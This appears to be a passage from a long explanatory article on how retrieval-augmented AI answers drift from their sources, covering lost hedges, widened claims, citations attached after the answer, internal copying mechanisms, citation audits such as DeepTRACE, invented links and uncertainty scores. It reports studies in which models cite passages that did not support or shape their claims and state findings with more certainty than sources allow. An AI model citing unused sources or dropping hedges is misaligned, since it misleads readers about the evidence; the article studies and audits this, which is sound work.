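To test this, Qiu and colleagues built 4,026 examples from HotpotQA by removing necessary facts, substituting unrelated passages or altering the answer. A classifier scored each passage as supporting, refuting or neutral. Averaging these scores gave a macro-F1 of 0.65, a measure of classification quality on which 1 is perfect. A method that also accounted for gaps and conflicts across the passages reached 0.90, and a model that read all the passages together reached 0.89. But on a separate benchmark of unsafe answers,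 the method that accounted for gaps and conflicts did much worse than GPT-4o (0.33 against 0.74 on a related measure). The results therefore support reading passages together more strongly than they support that particular method.

### Lost hedges and wider claims

A model can drop a hedge and copy everything else correctly. If a passage says a bridge probably opened in 1932 and the answer says it opened in 1932, the bridge, the year and the citation all match. Suppose "probably" means a 70% chance and readers take a flat statement to mean 98%. Even if the sources' hedges are perfectly calibrated, about 30 of 100 such answers will be wrong, while readers will expect only two to be.

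An answer that combines several passages may be too confident even if it keeps a hedge. If it depends on two independent facts, each with a 70% chance of being true, the chance that both are true is only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so saying "probably" once is still too confident.

Answers can widen the scope of a finding in much the same way. "In one trial, 40 adults who walked daily lost weight" is limited to a small group on one occasion. "Walking makes people lose weight" drops both limits. It also presents walking as the cause, which the trial could establish only by comparing the walkers with similar people who did not walk. Answers based on observational studies can make the same causal mistake. If a passage reports that people who sleep badly develop diabetes more often, the answer "poor sleep causes diabetes" goes too far, because a third factor could produce both.

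In 2025, Peters and Chin-Yee reported that language models made over-general claims when summarising scientific research. A model that summarises a study already has the text, so a failed search can't explain the problem. Requests for brevity may contribute, because qualifiers are the easiest words to cut without making a sentence ungrammatical.

Experiments on sufficiency provide little evidence of how often RAG systems give answers that claim more than their sources support. They mostly use factual questions with short answers, such as a name or a year. A judge that sorts responses into correct, declined and wrong has no category for an answer that is right but too certain. Qiu and colleagues count an answer as supported if the passages entail its central factual content, so an unqualified "1932" might pass even when the passage reads "probably 1932".

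In one example from *Sufficient Context*, the passages say that Ali lives in Paris and took a train from Paris to Marseille. Joren and colleagues count them as sufficient to name the country where he lives, because he almost certainly lives in France rather than in Paris, Texas. The answer "France" omits the "almost certainly". That is harmless here, but a label that can only be "sufficient" or "insufficient" cannot record how much certainty the passages justify.

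Models can sometimes preserve a source's level of certainty, as Gemini probably did with the printed IPCC confidence grades in the experiment by Lacombe and colleagues. Those grades come from a short fixed list, but ordinary cautious wording, such as "early results suggest" or "in this sample", varies much more and is easier to lose in a paraphrase.

### Citations attached after the answer

Some systems write the answer first and look for supporting documents afterwards. Their citations can help a reader check the answer but can't show where it came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, ask whether systems that receive the passages before they write also settle on an answer first and then find support for it. They call a citation faithful if the document is among those the model retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal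 effect on it.

Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. One passage says that Berlin is the capital, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. Citing the nightlife passage is plainly a mistake. A citation to the first passage, however, looks the same whether the model got the answer there or already knew it and then found a passage to match. They call this second process post-rationalization.

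Their experiment used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG. Its standard prompt makes it pick the relevant documents, choose which ones to cite, write an answer without citations, and then write it again with citations. The researchers recorded a short phrase that the model had cited, typically two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin". They added the phrase to the end of a different document, with no facts around it, and ran the question again.

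| Document that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The results show that a document can be cited even if it doesn't state the fact. The phrase alone rarely led to a citation, judging by the 12% for random documents, but it often did when the document also suited the subject.

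The experiment does not show that the answers came from memory, because the document the model originally cited stayed in the prompt. The model could have read the answer there and then added a superfluous citation. Wallat and colleagues also acknowledge that their test assumes the extra text leaves the model's internal process unchanged, an assumption they did not check.

The 57% figure is how often one model cited documents that the researchers had tampered with, not the share of citations that are unfaithful in normal use. But the paper's abstract gives it as evidence about "current attributed answers" in general, an example of widened scope. A RAG system that retrieved the abstract could repeat this broader claim with full support from its source. The paper's conclusion is more careful and calls for tests on more models and data.

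The altered dates in *Cited but Unused* are more direct evidence that models cite passages for claims they make from memory, because no passage contained the original date. Together, the two experiments show that models can cite passages that do not support a claim or did not influence it. How often they do so with unaltered passages is unknown.

### Copying heads and memory layers

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) proposes how a model's internal workings lead it to contradict or add to retrieved text that is accurate and relevant. A language model has a stack of layers, each of which adds to a running representation of the text in two steps. First, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, including the retrieved passages. Some heads, called copying heads, mainly carry tokens forward unchanged. Then a feed-forward network adds information that earlier research links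 to facts learned in training. On this account, unsupported claims appear when the copied information gets lost and the feed-forward networks in later layers add too much.

The first of their two scores measures use of the passages. For each attention head, it takes the 10% of passage tokens that receive the most attention, averages their vectors into *e*, and compares the result with the vector *x* of the token at which the model is writing:

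$$\text{external context score} = \frac{e \cdot x}{\lVert e \rVert \, \lVert x \rVert}$$

The score is high when the text the model writes resembles the text it attended to. The second score measures how much a feed-forward network changes the model's prediction of the next token, from $q_{\text{before}}$ to $q_{\text{after}}$:

$$\text{parametric knowledge score} = \text{JSD}(q_{\text{before}} \,\|\, q_{\text{after}})$$

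The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 if the two predictions are identical and about 0.69 if they have nothing in common. If a layer changes the probability of "1934" from 0.8 to 0.3 and that of "1932" from 0.2 to 0.7, the divergence is about 0.13, and the more likely answer changes from "1934" to "1932".

Sun and colleagues calculated both scores for Llama 2 7B on RAGTruth, a collection of RAG responses in which people have marked the unsupported parts. In 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the external context score was higher for supported responses than for unsupported ones. The later feed-forward networks showed the opposite pattern, with more change in unsupported responses. GPT-4o judged that attention had found the right text in 77.5% of the unsupported cases they checked, so the model had apparently failed to use the evidence in those cases.

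These are correlations, so the researchers also intervened. They replaced the attention of 32 copying heads with random noise and, separately, multiplied the output of five later feed-forward networks by ten. Each change reduced the probability of truthful responses more than the same change to neighbouring heads or networks did. This is causal evidence that these components affect whether the model produces supported text.

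This experiment is weaker evidence about how unsupported claims arise in practice. A tenfold boost is a drastic change, and one would expect noise in the heads that copy text to damage copying. The experiment also measured the probability of truthful responses, not the number of unsupported claims. A second intervention is more informative. Whenever the two scores indicated trouble, the researchers strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward networks, and GPT-4o judged the resulting responses more truthful overall. Since they changed both components together, the result can't show how much each contributed.

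Another of their findings fits less well with the idea that strong memories override the passages. When Llama could answer correctly from memory, its feed-forward networks added less than they did in unsupported responses, although one might expect them to add more. The parametric knowledge score measures any change a network makes to the prediction, so a high value may reflect guesswork as well as stored facts.

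Combining the two scores separated supported from unsupported responses with an AUROC of up to 0.75 for Llama 2 7B on RAGTruth, slightly ahead of the best rival method at 0.73. The scores are evidently informative, but they leave much of the difference between supported and unsupported responses unexplained. The study did not separately examine cases where responses drop hedges found in their sources, which might have another cause.

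### When the unsupported answer is true

Many unsupported answers are true, as the large share of correct but unsupported AI Overviews in Oumi's test suggests. If a model correctly recalls that a bridge is a steel arch, someone who only wants to know the type of bridge loses nothing.

However, a citation adds a second claim. The sentence "The bridge is a steel arch [3]" describes the bridge and also implies that the archive's passage supports that description. The passage gives only the opening year, so the second claim is false even though the first is true. Suppose the archive is right 95% of the time and the model's memory is right 70% of the time on such details. A reader who trusts the citation will be 95% confident in a claim that deserves 70% confidence. Among 100 such claims, the reader will expect five to be false, but 30 will be, and they will look the same as the true ones.

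A model may also answer from memory and then cite a passage that does support the answer. Wallat and colleagues count this citation as unfaithful too, because it misrepresents how the model reached the answer, but a reader who opens the passage still finds a real reason to believe the claim. The hidden reliance on memory matters more to whoever maintains the system, because they would expect the answer to change if the archive corrected its records, and the model might keep giving the old one.

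Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should either cite itself or omit the citation. For example, it could write "The bridge is a steel arch, although none of the retrieved passages mentions this," which would keep the true claim without inventing evidence for it.

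## Checking each claim and citation against the sources

An auditor can look for these mismatches with only the answer and the sources it lists. The audit has four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Mark which sources each claim cites, in a table with a row for each claim and a column for each source.
3. Read the sources and mark, in a second table of the same shape, which of them support each claim.
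4. Compare the two tables.

At the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues presented *DeepTRACE*, which automates this audit for public search and research products. A program collects each answer, its citations and the text of the listed web pages. A language model then splits the answer into claims and judges whether the pages support each one.

### A worked example

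Their example is an answer with seven statements, six of them relevant to the question, and five listed sources. It makes seven citations:

| Statement | Source cited | Does that source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | Neither does |
| 4 | 2 | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | Yes |
| 6 | 4 | No |
| 7 | None | |

Only statement 3 has no support in any listed source, so the share of unsupported statements is 1/6. Statement 6 is supported, but by a different source from the one it cites.

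Let $C_{ij}$ be 1 if statement *i* cites source *j*, and let $S_{ij}$ be 1 if source *j* supports statement *i*. Otherwise each is 0. Two more measures follow:

$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij} S_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}}, \qquad \text{citation thoroughness} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij} S_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}}$$

Four of the seven citations are accurate, so citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The support table has ten marks, so citation thoroughness is 4/10.

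The two repairs affect the measures differently. Deleting statement 3 would cut unsupported statements to 0/5 and raise citation accuracy to 4/5, but leave thoroughness at 4/10. Correcting the citation for statement 6 would raise citation accuracy to 5/7 and thoroughness to 5/10, but leave one statement unsupported.

A low thoroughness score may be harmless. In the bridge example, both the website and the blog that copied it support 1932. An answer that cites only the website scores 1/2 for that claim, and citing the blog too would give it a perfect score.

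### Choices that change the score

The results depend on how the auditor splits the answer. DeepTRACE keeps sentences whole, so "The bridge, a steel arch, opened in 1932" gets one mark for two facts. Its prompt lets the judge choose full, partial or no support, but its table records only yes or no. If every sentence contains three facts, and each fact has an independent 90% chance of being supported, all three will be supported in only 73% of sentences. An auditor who counts facts would then report 10% of them unsupported, while one who requires full support for each sentence would report 27% of sentences unsupported.

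Splitting sentences into single facts avoids this problem but can remove context. For example, "It opened in 1932" is unclear until someone replaces "It" with "The bridge". Giving the judge the surrounding text doesn't always help. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,913 claims from Japanese answers, and all four open models did worse when they were also given the question and the full response.

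The auditor also has to decide which sentences a citation covers. DeepTRACE assigns a citation to the statement that contains it. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. For a four-sentence paragraph with one closing citation, this rule produces four pairs to check, while DeepTRACE's produces one.

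### Public systems in August 2025

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked nine public systems 303 questions. They took 168 debate questions from ProCon, a website that presents both sides of disputed issues, and 135 research questions from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. The audit required about 80,000 judgements of whether a source supported a claim. The results describe the systems as they were on 27 August 2025, before the companies changed them.

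The published results have eleven columns, because some products appear in more than one mode. All figures are percentages.

| System | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | Overconfident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| You.com search | 30.8 | 68.3 | 19.4 |
| Bing search | 23.1 | 65.8 | 29.5 |
| Perplexity search | 31.6 | 49.0 | 81.6 |
| GPT-4.5 search | 47.0 | 39.8 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 search | 58.9 | 31.4 | 16.4 |
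| GPT-5 research | 12.5 | 79.1 | 15.2 |
| You.com research | 74.6 | 72.3 | 19.6 |
| You.com ARI research | 62.9 | 39.3 | Not given |
| Gemini research | 53.6 | 50.3 | 11.2 |
| Copilot research | 90.2 | 62.1 | 0.0 |
| Perplexity research | 97.5 | 58.0 | 5.6 |

Across the six research modes and GPT-5 search, between 12.5% and 97.5% of relevant statements had no support in any listed source. The research modes search repeatedly and write long reports, but five of the six had more unsupported statements than any of the four older search modes.

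Both ends of that range look doubtful. GPT-5's research mode has the same figure, 87.5%, for relevant statements, citation thoroughness and the share of sources needed. For three of the seven systems in the research table, the shares of relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%, although the definitions don't require this. That may be a coincidence or an error in the calculation.

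Perplexity's 97.5% rate of unsupported statements is hard to reconcile with its 58% citation accuracy. Its average research answer had about 30 statements and six citations, so three or four citations should lead to a source that supports the statement. But only 22.5% of the statements were relevant, and if 97.5% of those were unsupported, the average answer contained about 0.2 supported relevant statements. Averaging percentages over answers of different lengths could explain part of the gap. Copilot's figures have the same problem. The table is therefore better evidence that research modes often make unsupported statements than it is of any one product's rate.

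Onweller and colleagues gave 130 research questions to 14 newer models and found similar problems. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% of citations led to pages on the right topic, but only 39% to 77% of citations passed a fact check. A citation failed if the page contradicted the claim or did not mention it.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls two of the models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that passed fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute the fall to information overload. But longer research may also produce more detailed claims, which are easier to get wrong, so the fall may not mean that the models got worse at the same task.

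### Overconfidence on debate questions

DeepTRACE counts an answer as overconfident if it is one-sided and a language model rates the confidence of its wording 5 out of 5. An answer is one-sided unless it contains at least one statement for and one against the position implied in the question. The measure covers only the debate questions, so an unqualified answer of "1932" to the question about the bridge could never count as overconfident.

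This is very different from calibration, because DeepTRACE doesn't check whether answers are correct. A correct answer gets the label if it omits the other side, and one opposing statement is enough to keep the label off a false answer in the most confident wording. Some of the questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", also encourage one-sided answers.

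The measure is also a poor guide to whether an answer's claims are supported. Copilot's research mode had no overconfident answers because none of its one-sided answers got a 5 for confidence. Yet 94.8% of its answers to debate questions were one-sided, and most of its relevant statements had no support. The rating scale also mixes certainty with clarity, since a 5 means that the language is "very clear and confident". Muddled writing could therefore lower an answer's score without making its claims more cautious. On 100 answers, the ratings had a correlation of 0.72 with those of human annotators.

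### Errors in the support table

For support, the correlation between the language-model judge and human annotators was 0.62, again on 100 examples. If both marked half the pairs as supported, they agreed on 81% of them. The correlation doesn't show whether the judge was too lenient or too strict. The paper also calls the judge GPT-5 in the main text but GPT-4 in an appendix that mentions the human comparison, so the 0.62 may not apply to the model that produced the scores in the tables.

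Errors have a different effect when an answer lists many sources. A statement counts as unsupported only if the judge marks "no" for every source. If the judge wrongly marks "yes" with probability *f* for each of *n* sources, and its errors are independent, an unsupported statement escapes with probability:

$$P(\text{at least one false yes}) = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

With *f* = 5%, this is 23% for five sources and 60% for 18, about the average number that GPT-5's research mode listed. You.com's research mode listed 57 on average, yet 74.6% of its statements were still unsupported, which suggests that the judge's real rate of false acceptance was much lower than 5%. Even so, a longer source list gives a lenient judge more chances to accept an unsupported statement.

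A judge that overlooks real support makes the opposite error and marks a supported claim as unsupported, especially when the claim depends on one source. Missing pages can cause the same error. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues left out about 15% of the web pages because they could not fetch them; many were behind paywalls. A claim supported only by one of those pages would count as unsupported.

A "no" in the support table is also ambiguous, because the source may either contradict the claim or not address it. For the claim that the bridge opened in 1932, the city archive gets a "no" because it gives the year as 1934, and a page about fishing would get the same mark because it gives no year.

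### Entailment models and language-model judges

An entailment model can separate silence from contradiction. It takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) applies such a model to every chunk *k* of a source and scores each claim *c* by its best support minus its strongest contradiction:

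$$\text{score}(c) = \max_k P(\text{entails} \mid k, c) - \max_k P(\text{contradicts} \mid k, c)$$

Suppose the website supports 1932 with a probability of 0.95 and the archive contradicts it with a probability of 0.97. If the auditor pools the chunks from both sources, the score is −0.02, which reveals the conflict. A table that records only support would show one mark for 1932 and no sign of the conflict.

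The alternative is a general language model with written instructions, such as the DeepTRACE judge, which is more flexible but usually costs more. The two approaches overlap, since some recent specialised checkers are language models trained further for this one task.

Small specialised checkers and large general models are close in accuracy on existing benchmarks. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared MiniCheck, a small specialised checker, with GPT-4o on about 3,000 human-labelled claims from biographies. MiniCheck had a macro-F1 of 0.827, and GPT-4o had 0.840.

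The largest comparison uses LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 29,320 test claims from 11 data sets. It scores checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, so guessing scores 50%. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck at 77.4%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the best single checker on the public leaderboard had reached only 79.5% by November 2026. It also reports that an unnamed general-purpose frontier model scored 79.6% on a tenth of the claims.

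Hobbs and Hinson work for the company that built GauntletScore, which combines three models and also scored 79.5%. Their figures for rival systems come from the public leaderboard, so they are less open to bias. Checkers also do worse on some parts of the benchmark than the average suggests. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, the six leading checkers scored between 59% and 61%, not far above guessing.

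Two fast models in their test accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. If 20 of 100 claims are unsupported, a checker with those rates flags about 13 of them, along with about nine supported claims. The total of 22 flags is close to the true 20, but about 40% of the flags are wrong and about seven unsupported claims are missed. An audit can therefore estimate a system's error rate fairly well without reliably identifying which sentences are unsupported.

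*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer et al., 2026) compared eight language-model judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations, many with errors planted in the claims. One claim, for example, described a Taylor series as a finite sum but cited a textbook that calls it infinite. The judges' F1 scores for factual support ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the differences were within statistical error. The top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, cost about 27 times as much per decision as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which scored 0.72.

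Judges with similar F1 scores still differed in how lenient they were, so audits of the same answers can produce different rates of unsupported claims depending on the judge. The labels are also somewhat uncertain, because a panel of six language models proposed them and a person reviewed them. Two of the eight judges were also on that panel.

Other details of the test can matter as much as the kind of checker. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found that adding a few worked examples to the prompt significantly improved language-model judges. Niwa and colleagues found that scores fell when models had to find the relevant content in longer or multiple sources, as DeepTRACE's judge had to do with whole web pages. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. For MiniCheck on ExpertQA, *HalluGuard* reports a balanced accuracy of 59.2%, while *InFi-Check* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of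 72.9%.

With accuracy this close, it makes sense to use a cheap checker first and have people read the claims it flags and a sample of those it accepts. The sample is needed because a checker may miss a third of unsupported claims, and its output doesn't show which ones. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) chose its judges by testing several models and prompts on 320 private examples, and an auditor could choose a checker the same way with a smaller set of answers from the system under review.

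### How many sources the answer needs

DeepTRACE also measures source necessity, the share of listed sources needed to support all the supported statements. A low score means many of the listed sources are redundant. The natural way to calculate this share is to find the smallest set of sources in which at least one source supports each of those statements, which is known as the set-cover problem.

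Narayanan Venkit and colleagues instead describe a minimum vertex cover. They draw a line from each statement to each source that supports it, then look for the smallest set of points that touches every line. One claim with three supporting sources shows the difference:

| Calculation | Smallest solution | Source necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Set cover | Any one of the sources | 1/3 |
| Vertex cover, using any points | The claim itself, which touches all three lines | 0/3 |
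| Vertex cover, using sources only | All three sources | 3/3 |

Only the first result fits the idea of necessity. The paper's worked example gives 3/5, with sources 1, 2 and 3 as one solution. This is not a vertex cover restricted to sources, which would have to include source 5 because source 5 supports statement 5. It is a set cover if source 1, 2 or 3 also supports statement 5. The example therefore appears to use the right idea, but the paper names an algorithm for the wrong one, so the published percentages for source necessity are uncertain.

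Set cover is hard to compute for long lists, but with five sources an auditor can try all 32 combinations. The result doesn't show which source the model relied on, so the auditor also needs a removal test.

### Links that lead nowhere

Some citations have links that do not open. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the links that ten commercial systems gave in answer to research questions. Between 5% and 18% were dead, depending on the system. They looked for each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed the link as stale, meaning that the page once existed, if the archive had a copy, and as invented if it did not. Between 3% and 13% of all links were classed as invented.

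They report that research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. But almost three-quarters of the agents' links came from Gemini 2.5 Pro's research mode, which invented 13.3% of its links. OpenAI's research agent invented 3.5%, less than the average for ordinary search. The difference is therefore better evidence about Gemini's research mode than about research agents in general.

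Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invented links as lower bounds, which is doubtful. As their own footnote acknowledges, a real page counts as invented if its link has stopped working and the web archive never saved it. They also used a real browser to check 600 links that had given their program ambiguous responses, and found that 89% were live or only blocked automated visitors. Some links they counted as dead may have worked for a person.

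Invented links are easier to fix than unsupported claims. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and let them revise their answers to 435 questions. The share of broken links fell from between 5% and 16% to under 1%, although the tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links. But in tests by Onweller and colleagues, nearly all of GPT-5.4's links opened and only 48% of its citations passed the fact check. A model could also replace an invented link with a real page that doesn't support the claim.

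An audit should report dead links separately instead of dropping them. If 15% of citations lead to pages the auditor cannot open and 80% of the rest are accurate, the auditor has confirmed only 68% of all citations.

### Comparing the strength of claim and source

A support table can miss a lost hedge, because a judge may accept "the bridge opened in 1932" when the passage has "probably opened". An auditor can catch this by adding a step. For each claim and the passage that supports it, a person or a model rates how certain each text sounds, without seeing the other. The auditor then subtracts:

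$$\text{excess} = s(\text{claim}) - s(\text{passage})$$

If the excess is larger than a chosen margin, the claim is stronger than its source. The example below uses a margin of 0.1 and invented ratings of 0.98 for a flat statement, 0.7 for "probably" and 0.5 for "may".

| Passage | Claim | Excess | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge probably opened in 1932 | The bridge opened in 1932 | 0.28 | Yes |
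| The bridge may have closed in 1940 | The bridge probably closed in 1940 | 0.20 | Yes |
| The bridge opened in 1932 | The bridge probably opened in 1932 | −0.28 | No |

Rating the texts separately makes it less likely that their similar wording will hide the difference. DeepTRACE's confidence prompt could be a starting point, but it would have to be changed to rate single claims instead of whole answers and to ask only about certainty, not clarity. The new ratings would also have to be compared with human judgement, since a correlation of 0.72 for whole answers may not hold for single sentences.

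This step would miss claims that widen the scope of a finding. "Forty adults who walked daily lost weight" and "Walking makes people lose weight" would get similar ratings because neither is hedged. The auditor has to check separately whether the claim covers the same people, conditions and comparison as the passage, and whether it adds a causal claim. The prompt in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) includes part of this check, with instructions for judges to watch for numbers, units, experimental conditions, comparisons and qualifiers such as "approximately".

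A flagged claim needs a closer look, but it may turn out to be justified. Several independent sources in which a claim is only probable can together justify more certainty than any one of them, but copies of a single source cannot.

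## What uncertainty scores show once passages are in the prompt

Checking every claim against its sources takes time, so it helps to know which answers to check first. Token probability and agreement among samples could be used to choose them, since a system can compute both without a reference answer. But researchers developed most such scores for models that answer from memory. When the prompt includes passages, high probability or agreement may only mean that the passages make the answer easy to predict.

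### When ten answers copy one passage

Suppose the retriever returns only the local history website and the blog that copied it. The system asks ten times when the bridge opened, and the model answers 1932 every time, so the agreement is 1.0. If the retriever had returned only the archive's passage, the model might have answered 1934 ten times, and the agreement would again be 1.0. At most one of these dates is right. The system searches only once and samples all ten answers from the same passages, so agreement measures how firmly those passages point to an answer, not whether they are true.

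Agreement between repeated answers is more informative when the prompt contains no passages. A model that learned nothing about the bridge in training tends to give different years on different attempts, but if the prompt includes a passage, it can copy the same year from it ten times.

Token probability changes meaning in the same way, and for a short answer it measures almost the same thing as agreement between samples. If the model gives "1932" a probability *p*, the chance that ten independent samples all return 1932 is $p^{10}$. This is 3% at *p* = 0.7 and 82% at *p* = 0.98. If adding the website raises *p* from 0.7 to 0.98, both scores rise because of the same passage, so reporting "98% probable" alongside "ten out of ten" does not provide two independent checks of the answer.

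### Five axioms for uncertainty

*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) sets out five axioms for how uncertainty should change when a system adds passages to the prompt. The examples below assume that the archive's passage, which gives 1934, is the only one about the bridge.

| Axiom | Answer from memory | Answer with passages | Passages | Uncertainty should |
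|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1934 | 1934 | Support the answer | Fall |
| 2 | 1932 | 1932 | Contradict the answer | Rise |
| 3 | 1932 | 1934 | Support the new answer, contradict the old | Fall |
| 4 | 1934 | 1932 | Support the old answer, contradict the new | Rise |
| 5 | 1932 | 1932 | Irrelevant, such as a page about fishing | Stay about the same |

Let $\hat{a}_0$ be the answer from memory, $\hat{a}$ the answer with passages $\mathcal{P}$, and *U* the uncertainty score. Axiom 2 then reads:

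$$\hat{a} \equiv \hat{a}_0 \ \text{ and } \ \mathcal{P} \text{ contradicts } \hat{a} \;\Longrightarrow\; U(\hat{a} \mid q, \mathcal{P}) > U(\hat{a}_0 \mid q)$$

The axioms assume that the passages are true and do not contradict one another. The original bridge prompt violates both assumptions. If the prompt contained only the website, axiom 1 would require a model that already answered 1932 to become more certain of that answer. Soudani and colleagues acknowledge that the axioms also leave out cases where the model switches from one wrong answer to another.

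The experiments tested seven scores on two older models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, with 3,000 questions from each of three question sets. The table shows two of the scores for Llama 2 on PopQA, a set of questions about entities that range from famous to obscure. Predictive entropy is the average negative log-probability of ten sampled answers. The sum of eigenvalues is roughly the number of different meanings among the ten answers, so it is 1 if they all agree and 10 if they all differ. Rows 1 to 4 use passages from the retriever Contriever, and row 5 uses a randomly chosen passage.

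| Axiom | Uncertainty should | Predictive entropy | Sum of eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fall | 0.74 → 0.41 | 2.0 → 1.1 |
| 2 | Rise | 0.82 → 0.59 | 2.1 → 1.3 |
| 3 | Fall | 1.42 → 0.30 | 4.7 → 1.1 |
| 4 | Rise | 1.01 → 0.56 | 2.6 → 1.4 |
| 5 | Stay about the same | 0.90 → 0.91 | 2.3 → 2.2 |

Both scores fell in each of the first four cases, though they should have risen in two of them. Under axioms 2 and 4, the drops in the sum of eigenvalues were statistically significant, but the drops in predictive entropy were not.

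Across both models and all three question sets, the three scores that use only the sampled text never rose significantly under axiom 2 or 4. Predictive entropy did better on TriviaQA, where it usually rose under axiom 4, as the axiom requires. Results for axiom 5 were mixed. For Llama 2, irrelevant passages often made unchanged answers slightly less certain, which violates the axiom but isn't overconfidence.

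To test axiom 2, Soudani and colleagues treated an answer as supported if it matched the reference answer and as contradicted if it did not, without comparing it with the passages. Some of the wrong answers may therefore have been paired with passages that didn't address the question, in which case there was no reason to expect uncertainty to rise. A second version of the test used an entailment model and gave similar results, but it counted passages that didn't address an answer as supporting it.

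On PopQA, Mistral's average sum of eigenvalues fell from 4.2 without passages to 1.1 with a random passage, the same as with a passage chosen because it contained the answer. Yet when the random passage left the answer unchanged, the score rose slightly, from 1.2 to 1.5. The overall fall must therefore come from questions on which the answer changed. The model may have copied a name from the passage each time, or replied ten times that the passage didn't contain the answer. Either would lower the score, because it falls when the ten responses agree, whether or not they are correct.

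A score that violates the axioms can still be useful. With passages in the prompt, the average predictive entropy in the table is 0.30 or 0.41 for correct answers and 0.56 or 0.59 for wrong ones, so it still separates them to some extent. But a threshold chosen without passages would now accept many wrong answers, because wrong answers that averaged 0.82 without passages average 0.59 with them.

Soudani and colleagues also used the axioms to adjust existing scores. They multiply the uncertainty by a factor that depends on whether the answer changed and on how strongly a checker such as MiniCheck finds that the passages support it:

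$$U_{\text{adjusted}} = \bigl(1.20 - 0.05\,E - 0.05\,R_0 - 0.90\,R\bigr)\,U$$

*E* is the similarity of the two answers, and $R_0$ and *R* are the support for the old and new answers, all between 0 and 1. The adjustment multiplies the uncertainty of an unchanged answer by 0.20 if the answer is fully supported and by 1.15 if it has no support. For Llama 2 with Contriever, it raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.67 to 0.76 on Natural Questions, from 0.73 to 0.80 on TriviaQA and from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA. The gains were smaller for Mistral, and its AUROC on TriviaQA fell by about 0.01.

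The adjusted scores still did not satisfy axiom 2. For Llama 2, the four scores rose for fewer than half of the answers that should have become less certain. Multiplying by 1.15 cannot offset a fall from 2.1 to 1.3. The better AUROC probably comes from the support check itself, which also lowers the uncertainty score of an answer copied from a false passage by 70% to 80%, depending on whether the model already gave that answer from memory.

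### Perplexity with good and poor passages

With the passages in the prompt, the perplexity of an answer of *T* tokens is:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, q, \mathcal{P})\Bigr)$$

A four-token answer has a perplexity of 1.1 if the model gives each token a probability of 0.9. If someone changes one token to a year that appears in no passage, and the model gives that year a probability of 0.01, the perplexity rises to 3.4. But if the passages omit the year and the model recalls one from memory with a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is again 1.1, although no passage supports the answer.

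Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, tested both situations. They first took supported answers from four models on two question sets, HotpotQA and SQuAD, and had the model produce versions with one unsupported change, such as a different date or an added detail. They matched the two groups by length so that a detector could not succeed by counting words. Perplexity separated supported from altered answers with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91 in all eight combinations of model and question set, while length alone scored 0.50 to 0.53.

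That test favours perplexity, because an altered answer contains a detail the model would probably not have chosen, whereas a real unsupported answer is entirely in the model's own words. In a second test, Ansari and Agrahari therefore let the models answer freely from one to four retrieved passages, and language models judged whether the passages supported each answer. The table shows the AUROC of perplexity in the two combinations where it failed with one passage, with the number of unsupported answers out of 100 in brackets.

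| Passages | Gemma 3 4B on HotpotQA | Qwen2.5 14B on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.285 (71) | 0.200 (93) |
| 2 | 0.754 (30) | 0.757 (43) |
| 3 | 0.790 (32) | 0.759 (43) |
| 4 | 0.825 (26) | 0.827 (48) |

An AUROC of 0.200 means that in four out of five comparisons between a supported and an unsupported answer, the unsupported one had the lower perplexity. Choosing the answer with lower perplexity would have done worse than choosing at random. Ansari and Agrahari attribute this to missing evidence. When the only passage lacked the decisive fact, the model often completed a plausible answer from memory.

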